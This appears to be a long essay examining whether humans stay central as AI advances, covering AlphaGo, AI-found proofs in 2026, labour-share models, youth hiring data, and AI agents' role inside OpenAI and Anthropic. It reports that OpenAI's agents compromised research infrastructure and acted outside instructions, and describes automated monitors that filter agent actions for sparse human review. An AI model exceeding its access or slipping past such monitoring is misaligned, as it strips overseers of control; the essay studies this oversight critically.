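People expected Go to be harder for computers than chess because it has far more possible positions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by 4 games to 1. It beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by 3 to 0 in May 2017.

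Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player again, there was an entity nobody could defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with the South Korean players' association, so AI was not his only reason. But in 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game after losing to AlphaGo. Lee is the clearest example in these fields of someone whose sense of human worth was damaged by a machine, and Freud's story about Copernicus has no such example.

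Most professionals kept playing. Shin Jin-seo studies AI moves so closely that his Korean nickname is a pun on "artificial intelligence". In 2022 he earned more than 1.4 billion won, slightly above the record Lee set in 2014. Go had been losing players in Japan and South Korea for decades before AlphaGo, so a further decline since then would be poor evidence of how AI affects a game.

The best evidence about the quality of human play comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023). The study used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If those chances were 52 and 55 per cent, the player's move was 3 percentage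 points worse. The comparison required 58 billion simulated positions, about 10,000 for each move.

Shin and colleagues found that the quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived. They also found that, after AlphaGo, players more often made moves that no professional in the records had played before in the same situation, and that these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

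This result calls for caution because the judge is itself a program, so players who copy programs will score well almost by definition. A move can also count as new because no human had tried it, even if the player learned it from a machine. The study is good evidence that professionals now play better, but weaker evidence that they have become more creative.

Superhuman Go programs also turned out to have an odd weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while drawing its moves elsewhere on the board. A beginner might have seen the danger, but it took another program, searching through a huge number of games, to find the tactic.

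### Mathematics in 2026

No single match marked the change in mathematics, but it came within about a year. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a December 2025 interview in which the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. The First Proof project then tested models that were public by late May 2026 on ten research problems whose solutions nobody had posted online. Expert referees accepted at least one AI solution for each of seven problems, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

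On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems. In *Open No More* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. People had solved none of these, and the model solved roughly one in eleven.

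Three proofs from the following weeks show more clearly what people still did.

In 1991 Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. Three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to 杨's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026. The proof depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but people still had to understand it. OpenAI describes such manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

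The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. It implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains the link in three steps:

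1. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. The conjecture is that any such polynomial, if its value varies noticeably, has at least one influential bit, meaning one that has a noticeable effect on the result. The new proof puts that influence at roughly 1/d⁶ or more for a polynomial of degree d.
3. An ordinary computer can therefore read an influential bit, look for the next one, and continue until the answer is almost certain. The number of bits it reads grows only as a power of T.

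David Turturean found the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system built at the start-up Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof has a Lean certificate. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford also worked through it, using Anthropic's public models, and wrote an explanation that connects its main steps to earlier mathematics. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) state in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that neither company paid them. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he announced it, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

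The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

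Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude for months. Torres (2026), citing *Quanta Magazine* in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. So an expert's guidance may still have mattered for the hardest problem. McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge in *After the heroes* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

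Checking the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted it. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand, which matters because a computer can just as easily confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. The checking also involved AI. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that he ran his tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

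Understanding the proof will take far longer. Alpöge published no readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as 60,000. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the day of the announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

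### Who sets the aims of mathematics

People posed all three problems years or generations before a machine solved them. But different people now decide what to work on next. OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to give its model, and Alpöge discussed the timing of his announcement with Anthropic's leadership. Mathematicians elsewhere did not have access to the models behind the October release and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Influence has moved from universities to companies, but so far there is little sign that it has moved to machines.

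AI can still distort mathematics. In his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (October 2026), Tao argues that AI companies prioritise mathematical problem-solving because it suits their training methods. Solving problems used to be a good sign that mathematics was healthy, since each solution tended to produce new techniques and train students. Tao thinks that pursuing solutions alone now does harm.

Mathematicians' disagreement about how much they have lost is largely about what mathematics is for. Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, denies that its main purpose is to prove theorems. His example is Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula built from roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians more or less forgot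 Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI has yet to show that it can do what Galois did. He calls it irresponsible of Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, to predict that within a few years AI will be superhuman at conjectures and definitions as well as proofs.

Klainerman wrote before the Riemann proof, but his argument doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is. Examples of AI inventing something are better evidence against him. The local smoothing proof relied on a newly constructed equation. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found "a completely new bizarre code" in OpenAI's October proof of a problem she had worked on for years. Neither the equation nor the code is a theory on the scale of Galois's, but they make it hard to argue that AI only searches among ideas people have already had.

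Tao instead argues that mathematicians shouldn't consider a proof finished until somebody can explain it well, even if a computer has verified every step. He divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, having other mathematicians accept it, and absorbing it into the textbooks. AI has sped up the first two enormously. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) conclude in *Mathematics of the Future* that universities should hire people less for their papers and more for how well they discuss mathematics.

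This defence of the human role is reasonable, but mathematicians already use AI in the later stages too. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she got a clearer statement of one step by asking OpenAI's model. Blanc and colleagues also had AI assistance with their exposition. If models learn to explain proofs well, mathematicians will read the explanations instead of writing them. Tao's last two stages would still need people, because mathematicians can only accept a proof by thinking about it themselves.

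Mathematicians have had more mixed reactions than Lee. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the responses he read generally positive and encouraging, though he wrote before the October release. Klainerman reports that many young researchers wonder whether the career still makes sense. Aaronson felt satisfied that his conjecture was true, disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, and tired. Figures on jobs, pay and student numbers can't yet show any effect. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, which will delay any fall in the number of mathematicians even if nobody needs their proofs.

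### How far games and proofs generalise

Chess, Go and mathematics suit AI unusually well. Tao lists three features that make proofs suitable: anyone can check them objectively, they need nothing from the physical world, and there is a huge digital record to learn from. Games have all three, and a program can also play itself millions of times, with a clear result each time. Running a hospital or a foreign ministry has these advantages to a much lesser degree, so we can't infer from chess and mathematics when machines will be better at either job.

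The main counterargument comes from Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. That category is large, and it can grow, since much of engineering consists of turning vague wishes into things people can measure.

The more serious limit on the chess comparison is that people keep games for their own enjoyment. Spectators want to see how a person copes with pressure, much as they watch sprinters although a motorcycle is faster. Chess organisers can therefore ban engines and lose nothing. A ban in research would sacrifice results, which are the purpose of the work. A theorem is just as true if a program proves it, and a patient doesn't care whether a person or a program found the drug. People may well keep their central place in games while losing it in research and production.

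Chess is also a poor model for employment because few people make a living playing it. The audience follows a small number of stars, and most players pay to take part. To replace ordinary jobs, an economy would need a great many jobs in which customers insist on a person.

Mathematics belongs partly to each kind of activity. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", as Yates points out, and all of them became established theorems in November 2026, whether or not anybody understood why. The human mathematician was dispensable for someone who only needs to use those results. But someone who wants to know why the primes behave as they do is more like a chess player, and no machine can understand this for them. The number of mathematicians a society supports may then depend on how much it will pay for understanding it doesn't strictly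 need.

Humans have kept authority over chess, which is encouraging but weak evidence that they will keep it elsewhere. No chess federation gains an advantage over its rivals by letting an engine set the rules, but a company might gain a lot by letting a better decision-maker choose its investments, as might an AI laboratory by letting its models direct research. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure to hand over such decisions. That pressure was never present in chess, so the game can't show whether people would resist it.

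## Whether human work stays central: economic models and labour data

Few people make a living from chess or theorems, so a test of whether production still needs human work has to cover the whole economy. Economists usually start with the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been about 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. The dataset they cite begins in 1950, so the figure for earlier decades depends on rougher estimates, but economists had noticed the stability by 1939, when John Maynard Keynes called it "a bit of a miracle".

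### How economists compute the labour share

Statisticians calculate the labour share by adding up wages, salaries and benefits, then dividing by national income or gross domestic product (GDP). Self-employment makes this difficult. If a self-employed plumber earns 80,000 dollars a year, some of it comes from working and some from owning a van and tools, but the accounts don't separate the two.

Suppose that of every 100 dollars of a country's income, employees earn 50, self-employed people 15 and owners of capital 35. The labour share is 65 per cent if statisticians count all self-employment income as pay for work, 50 per cent if they count none of it, and about 59 per cent if they split it in the same proportion as the other income. US statisticians calculate the official figure by assuming that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby,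 Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in that figure over the previous quarter-century to the way statisticians estimated self-employed people's pay.

Economists also disagree about whether to subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment before calculating labour's share. GDP includes this spending, but nobody can take it home as income. If replacement takes 15 dollars out of every 100, a labour share of 60 per cent of GDP is about 71 per cent of what remains. Computers and software need replacing often, so as firms use more of them, labour's share of GDP can fall while its share of the remainder stays the same.

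Even so, a real fall since 2000 seems likely. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) puts labour's share in US private business at 65 per cent in 1950, 67 per cent in both 1975 and 2000, and 58 per cent in 2023. It also estimates that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The task figures are shaky because they came from asking ChatGPT's research tool. But if they are even roughly right, machines took over most of the tasks people still did in 1950 while labour's share fell by only seven points, which makes that share a poor guide to how much of the work people do.

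### How easily machines replace people

The share can hold up partly because machines often make human work more valuable. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms increase the number of machines per worker by σ per cent. When σ is below 1, firms mostly need machines and people together, as with lorries and drivers. When it is above 1, firms can replace people with machines fairly easily.

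A constant-elasticity production function makes the effect on income exact:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + bL^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is machine input, L is human work, and a and b are constants. If each unit of machine input or human work earns what one more unit of it would add to output, the ratio of machine income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose labour starts with 60 per cent of income and machines with 40 per cent, so the ratio of machine income to labour income is 0.67. Machine input then grows tenfold while human work stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and labour's share rises to 1/1.067, or about 94 per cent. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises by a factor of √10 to 2.1 and labour's share falls to about 32 per cent.

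| Elasticity σ | Labour share after the change | Output, compared with before | Wages, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |

Labour's share rises in the first row because, with ten times as many lorries and no more drivers, an extra lorry is nearly worthless and drivers can charge a great deal. In the last row, labour's share falls by almost half, but wages still nearly double because total output has grown so much. Labour's share can therefore fall without making workers poorer.

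Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of σ between 0.3 and 0.7, which would be reassuring for workers. They also note that computers' share of US private business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. But these estimates come from a period when machines could do only some kinds of work. In the equation above, extra machines can never reduce wages, because people always contribute something that machines don't. AI could change that by learning the tasks people still do, so in recent models economists treat production as a long list of tasks and ask which ones machines can take over.

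### If machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes the clearest case for a vanishing labour share. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and "supplementary" tasks, which don't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

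In this model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck tasks, though people may keep some supplementary ones. A worker's pay then can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. It doesn't fall to zero, because computing power is still scarce and a person who does the job frees some of it for other uses. But the number of people is fixed in the model while computing power grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. It can be no higher than

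H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing power and H is the amount needed to reproduce all human work.

Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If reproducing a person's work takes as much computing as their brain does, eight billion people supply roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second, so the ceiling on labour's share is still close to 100 per cent. Computer capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that pace it would match all human brains in three or four decades, and the ceiling would fall to 50 per cent. This could happen much sooner if AI systems need less computing than a brain to do the same job.

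Restrepo also concludes that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always move as a group to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would not accept less in total than they earned then. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land or energy. The conclusion applies only to workers as a whole, so some could still lose heavily. Their wages could stay above zero but not cover the cost of living, just as the work of farm horses came to be worth less than the cost of keeping them.

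Wages also depend on what limits the pace of automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages keep rising. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

The main assumption is that AI will eventually be able to do every human task. If that is right, the economy could withstand a general strike. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

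### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion about wages. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines take over the easiest first. Each newly automated task raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding people into fewer remaining tasks. In their model, the productivity effect is stronger at first and the crowding effect is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

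Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling as automation advances. In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labour. Wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines do 91 per cent. Only people can do the remaining 9 per cent, but there are more than enough workers for those tasks, so labour is no longer scarce. Building more machines can make it scarce again, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

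Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some are always left, and wages rise at about the pace of the past century.
- **AGI in 20 years:** machines can eventually do everything, growth is much faster, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- **AGI in five years:** the same happens sooner, with even faster growth.
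- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

The result depends most on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh support such a limit on the grounds that a brain can only do a finite amount of computing. They also show that society could avoid the collapse by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people even when machines could do them.

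A collapse in wages need not contradict Restrepo, because the two papers use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. Restrepo's guarantee likewise compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. Neither result implies that people will keep earning what they do in 2026, since those earnings already depend heavily on machines.

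### Weak links and the last few tasks

Charles Jones, who worked with Tonetti on the automation estimates, expects slower change because production depends on its weakest links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as observing that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate and use the answer.

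Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines did some set of tasks with unlimited productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one task can make up for another. They consider mental work that accounts for a third of income. If σ is 0.3, their preferred value, perfect automation of that work raises output by a little under a fifth. If σ is 0.5, output rises by half, and if σ is 0.75, it more than triples. The calculation leaves displaced workers idle, so the gain would be larger if they moved to the remaining tasks.

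The long-run outcome depends on what happens to the final few per cent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities that differ only in this respect.

| The last tasks | Labour share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always have to do 3 per cent of tasks | Rises to 100% | Falls to a low rate |
| The human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero | Stays near 64% | Keeps speeding up |
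| Machines eventually do every task | Falls to zero | Explodes |

In the first row, people do hardly any of the work but earn nearly all the income, because machine work is so plentiful that it is almost free. A high labour share can therefore mean that human work is limiting production, not that people do most of the work.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In this case the three paths are almost identical for 75 years, so nobody could use growth or labour-share data from the next few decades to tell which one the economy was on. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model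 stops working.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also argues that weak links could bring forward the dangers of AI while delaying its benefits. Someone who used AI to break a single essential link, for example by hacking the financial system, could do enormous harm.

The weak-links argument relies on σ staying well below 1, which is less certain over decades than over a few years. Firms can redesign production to avoid a human bottleneck instead of speeding it up. Lift manufacturers, for instance, installed buttons so that passengers could operate the lifts themselves. If AI makes such redesign easier, historical estimates of σ will be too low.

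### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on jobs so far. The researchers used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

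They found no general loss of jobs, but they left out firms that closed, so their figures may overstate employment growth. Employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

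Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work.

A gap of about 19 per cent can arise without any of these young people being out of work. If exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the first kind to the second, exposed jobs then employ 90 and less exposed jobs 110, a gap of 18 per cent. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, so much of the gap could come from young people taking different jobs.

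The cause is also uncertain. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. Interest rates are an obvious alternative, because they rose steeply in 2022 and made firms more cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that rates wouldn't explain why the losses depend on both age and the way people use AI. But they also report that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

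### Hiring in France and Canada

French data show a similar fall in hiring with no visible fall in the number of employees. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

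These findings are compatible. A firm with 100 employees that normally loses and replaces 20 a year can cut its hiring to 14 without shrinking if only 14 leave. Existing staff notice little, but six fewer beginners are hired. Comparing firms can't establish AI's effect, though, because those that adopt AI may already have been growing faster. Remote work also complicates the analysis. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring for office jobs fell by 28 per cent, and that jobs that are easier to do from home tend to be easier to automate.

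Statistics Canada was more sceptical. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that young Canadians may be finding it harder to get work, but not necessarily because of AI. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests the job market was weak for all beginners. But in the American data, young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs. The two studies may disagree because the countries' economies differed, even if AI had the same effect in both.

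None of these studies can measure AI's total effect on employment. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, explains that too little time has passed and that firms' use of AI is still modest. The best-supported finding is that fewer young people are starting careers in some exposed occupations, and AI is probably part of the reason. This deserves attention because the number of new entrants can fall long before the total does, as happened with horses. But production is still very far from being able to continue without most of its workers.

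### Income without work

Even if the labour share fell sharply, AI might not be the cause. A firm that faces little competition can raise its prices and keep more of its revenue as profit while still needing its workers as much as before.

If people lost their place in production, they could still live well on income from capital, as in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the richest 1 per cent of American households own about half of all company shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the proceeds.

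Political authority could survive as well. The nearest examples are countries with large oil incomes, which depend on very few people's work. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a major oilfield in 1969, and its voters still choose the governments that manage the money. The Gulf monarchies share much of their oil wealth with their citizens but give them far less say in government. A government that gets much of its income without its people's labour can therefore still answer to them, though it helps if they had political power before the money arrived. But Norway still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody's work.

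A high labour share wouldn't prove that people were in charge either. If people always had to do the last 3 per cent of tasks, they could earn nearly all of a country's income while AI systems assigned them their work each day.

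## Who makes the decisions where AI is in use

To find out who makes the decisions, researchers have to look at organisations and people who already use AI heavily, because figures on pay and jobs don't measure this. The answer matters a great deal for the claim, since authority is the sense of "centre" that most concerns Humm and Harari.

### From doing a task to setting the aims

An AI system can contribute to a decision in several ways. In an office that pays disability benefits, it can do a task, such as summarising a claimant's file. It can recommend refusing the claim, with an official then considering the case. It can decide the claim, so that a refusal takes effect without anyone considering it. As well as deciding claims, it can set the office's aims, such as paying everyone who qualifies or cutting the bill by a tenth.

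Figures on heavy AI use mostly measure tasks rather than decisions. OpenAI says that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85 per cent of their AI output on Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. That percentage would be the same whether these employees had handed over their judgement or only their typing.

People lose authority only if AI systems make the decisions or set the aims. Even when software makes a decision, people keep authority over it if they chose the rule and can change it. Whether a system recommends or decides depends on what officials do, not on the official procedure, so if an official signs every refusal without reading it, the system is deciding.

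### What agents do at OpenAI

AI laboratories have the best systems and staff who know how to use them. If people were losing authority at work, it would probably show there early.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how quickly agents took on work in the company's research organisation. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. After attendance fell at sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, one team stopped holding them.

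*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 workdays as research output, but OpenAI measured how long its agents ran. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress adds a full workday to the total.

Agents still often needed help. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months. The figure doesn't separate small corrections from changes of direction, so it doesn't measure how much people decided.

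OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

This is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because OpenAI measured the fraction in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A one-page plan may take ten thousand lines of code to carry out. If a researcher asked an agent which of three projects to pursue and followed its advice, that advice would shape months of work but account for very few tokens.

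The report states that "People still set our research priorities", and that people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It gives no figures for this, but OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 support it. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. For two weeks it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. Incidents in which models act outside their instructions show that AI systems can act independently, but not that they have institutional authority, and in this case people overruled the systems.

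In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, and this offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The episode shows that stopping one project may do little to slow the company's work overall. Managers might still have been able to slow it, since nobody had ordered a general slowdown.

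The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on a follow-up that OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the rise may reflect better choices of task.

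The follow-up's finding on where ideas come from is closer to the question of authority. Staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Agents at OpenAI have therefore begun to help design research, while people still choose which designs to pursue.

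### Machines that supervise machines

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses more directly how much control people have, by grading the company's research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, says that Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. In Anthropic's example, Claude works out why a pipeline has failed, fixes it and checks that the fix works, but seeks an engineer's permission before putting it into use.

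The 26 per cent figure doesn't show whether the engineer's permission is a real decision or a reflex. The figures on supervision are more revealing. Claude agents took more than a billion actions in August. An automatic monitor checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People then looked at about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

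This arrangement can still leave people in charge, much as a tax authority controls taxpayers by auditing a few of them, if the cases are selected well. At Anthropic, AI systems do most of the selecting, so the people at the top see the problems that other AI systems flag for them. Moon and Boudreaux would call that a form of agenda control. As a simple safeguard, people could also read some transcripts chosen at random, including ones that no monitor had flagged.

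### How far to trust a laboratory's account

OpenAI sells the agents it reports on, so it has a reason to make them look productive. It also wants regulators to believe that people are in control. These motives can conflict, but together they favour the picture the company presents, in which agents do a great deal and people decide everything important.

The measurements also have limitations. An AI classifier judged whether OpenAI's agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those tasks are likely to include the open-ended work where judgement matters most. Anthropic likewise used Claude to study and grade Claude's share of the work. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks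 in inference, the running of finished models.

Staff surveys don't fill these gaps. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent. If they meant it, going back to work without agents would already be a major setback. But the choice was hypothetical. In a May review, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had concluded that a staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

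Outside evaluators can help, within limits that the companies set. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgement because they can't check that evidence themselves.

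### When approval is only a formality

Courts, benefit offices and insurers have used much simpler software for years, mostly statistical scores and fixed rules. These systems barely count as AI in the sense of machines that reason and plan, but they show what happens to human approval once an organisation has a machine's recommendation.

In 2014 Polish job centres began to use a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, so the program in effect made the decision. The reported reasons clerks rarely changed the result included lack of time and fear of what supervisors would say. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished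 it the next year.

The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme example. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology and that it reviewed claims only after patients had been treated, but neither point suggests that a doctor considered the cases.

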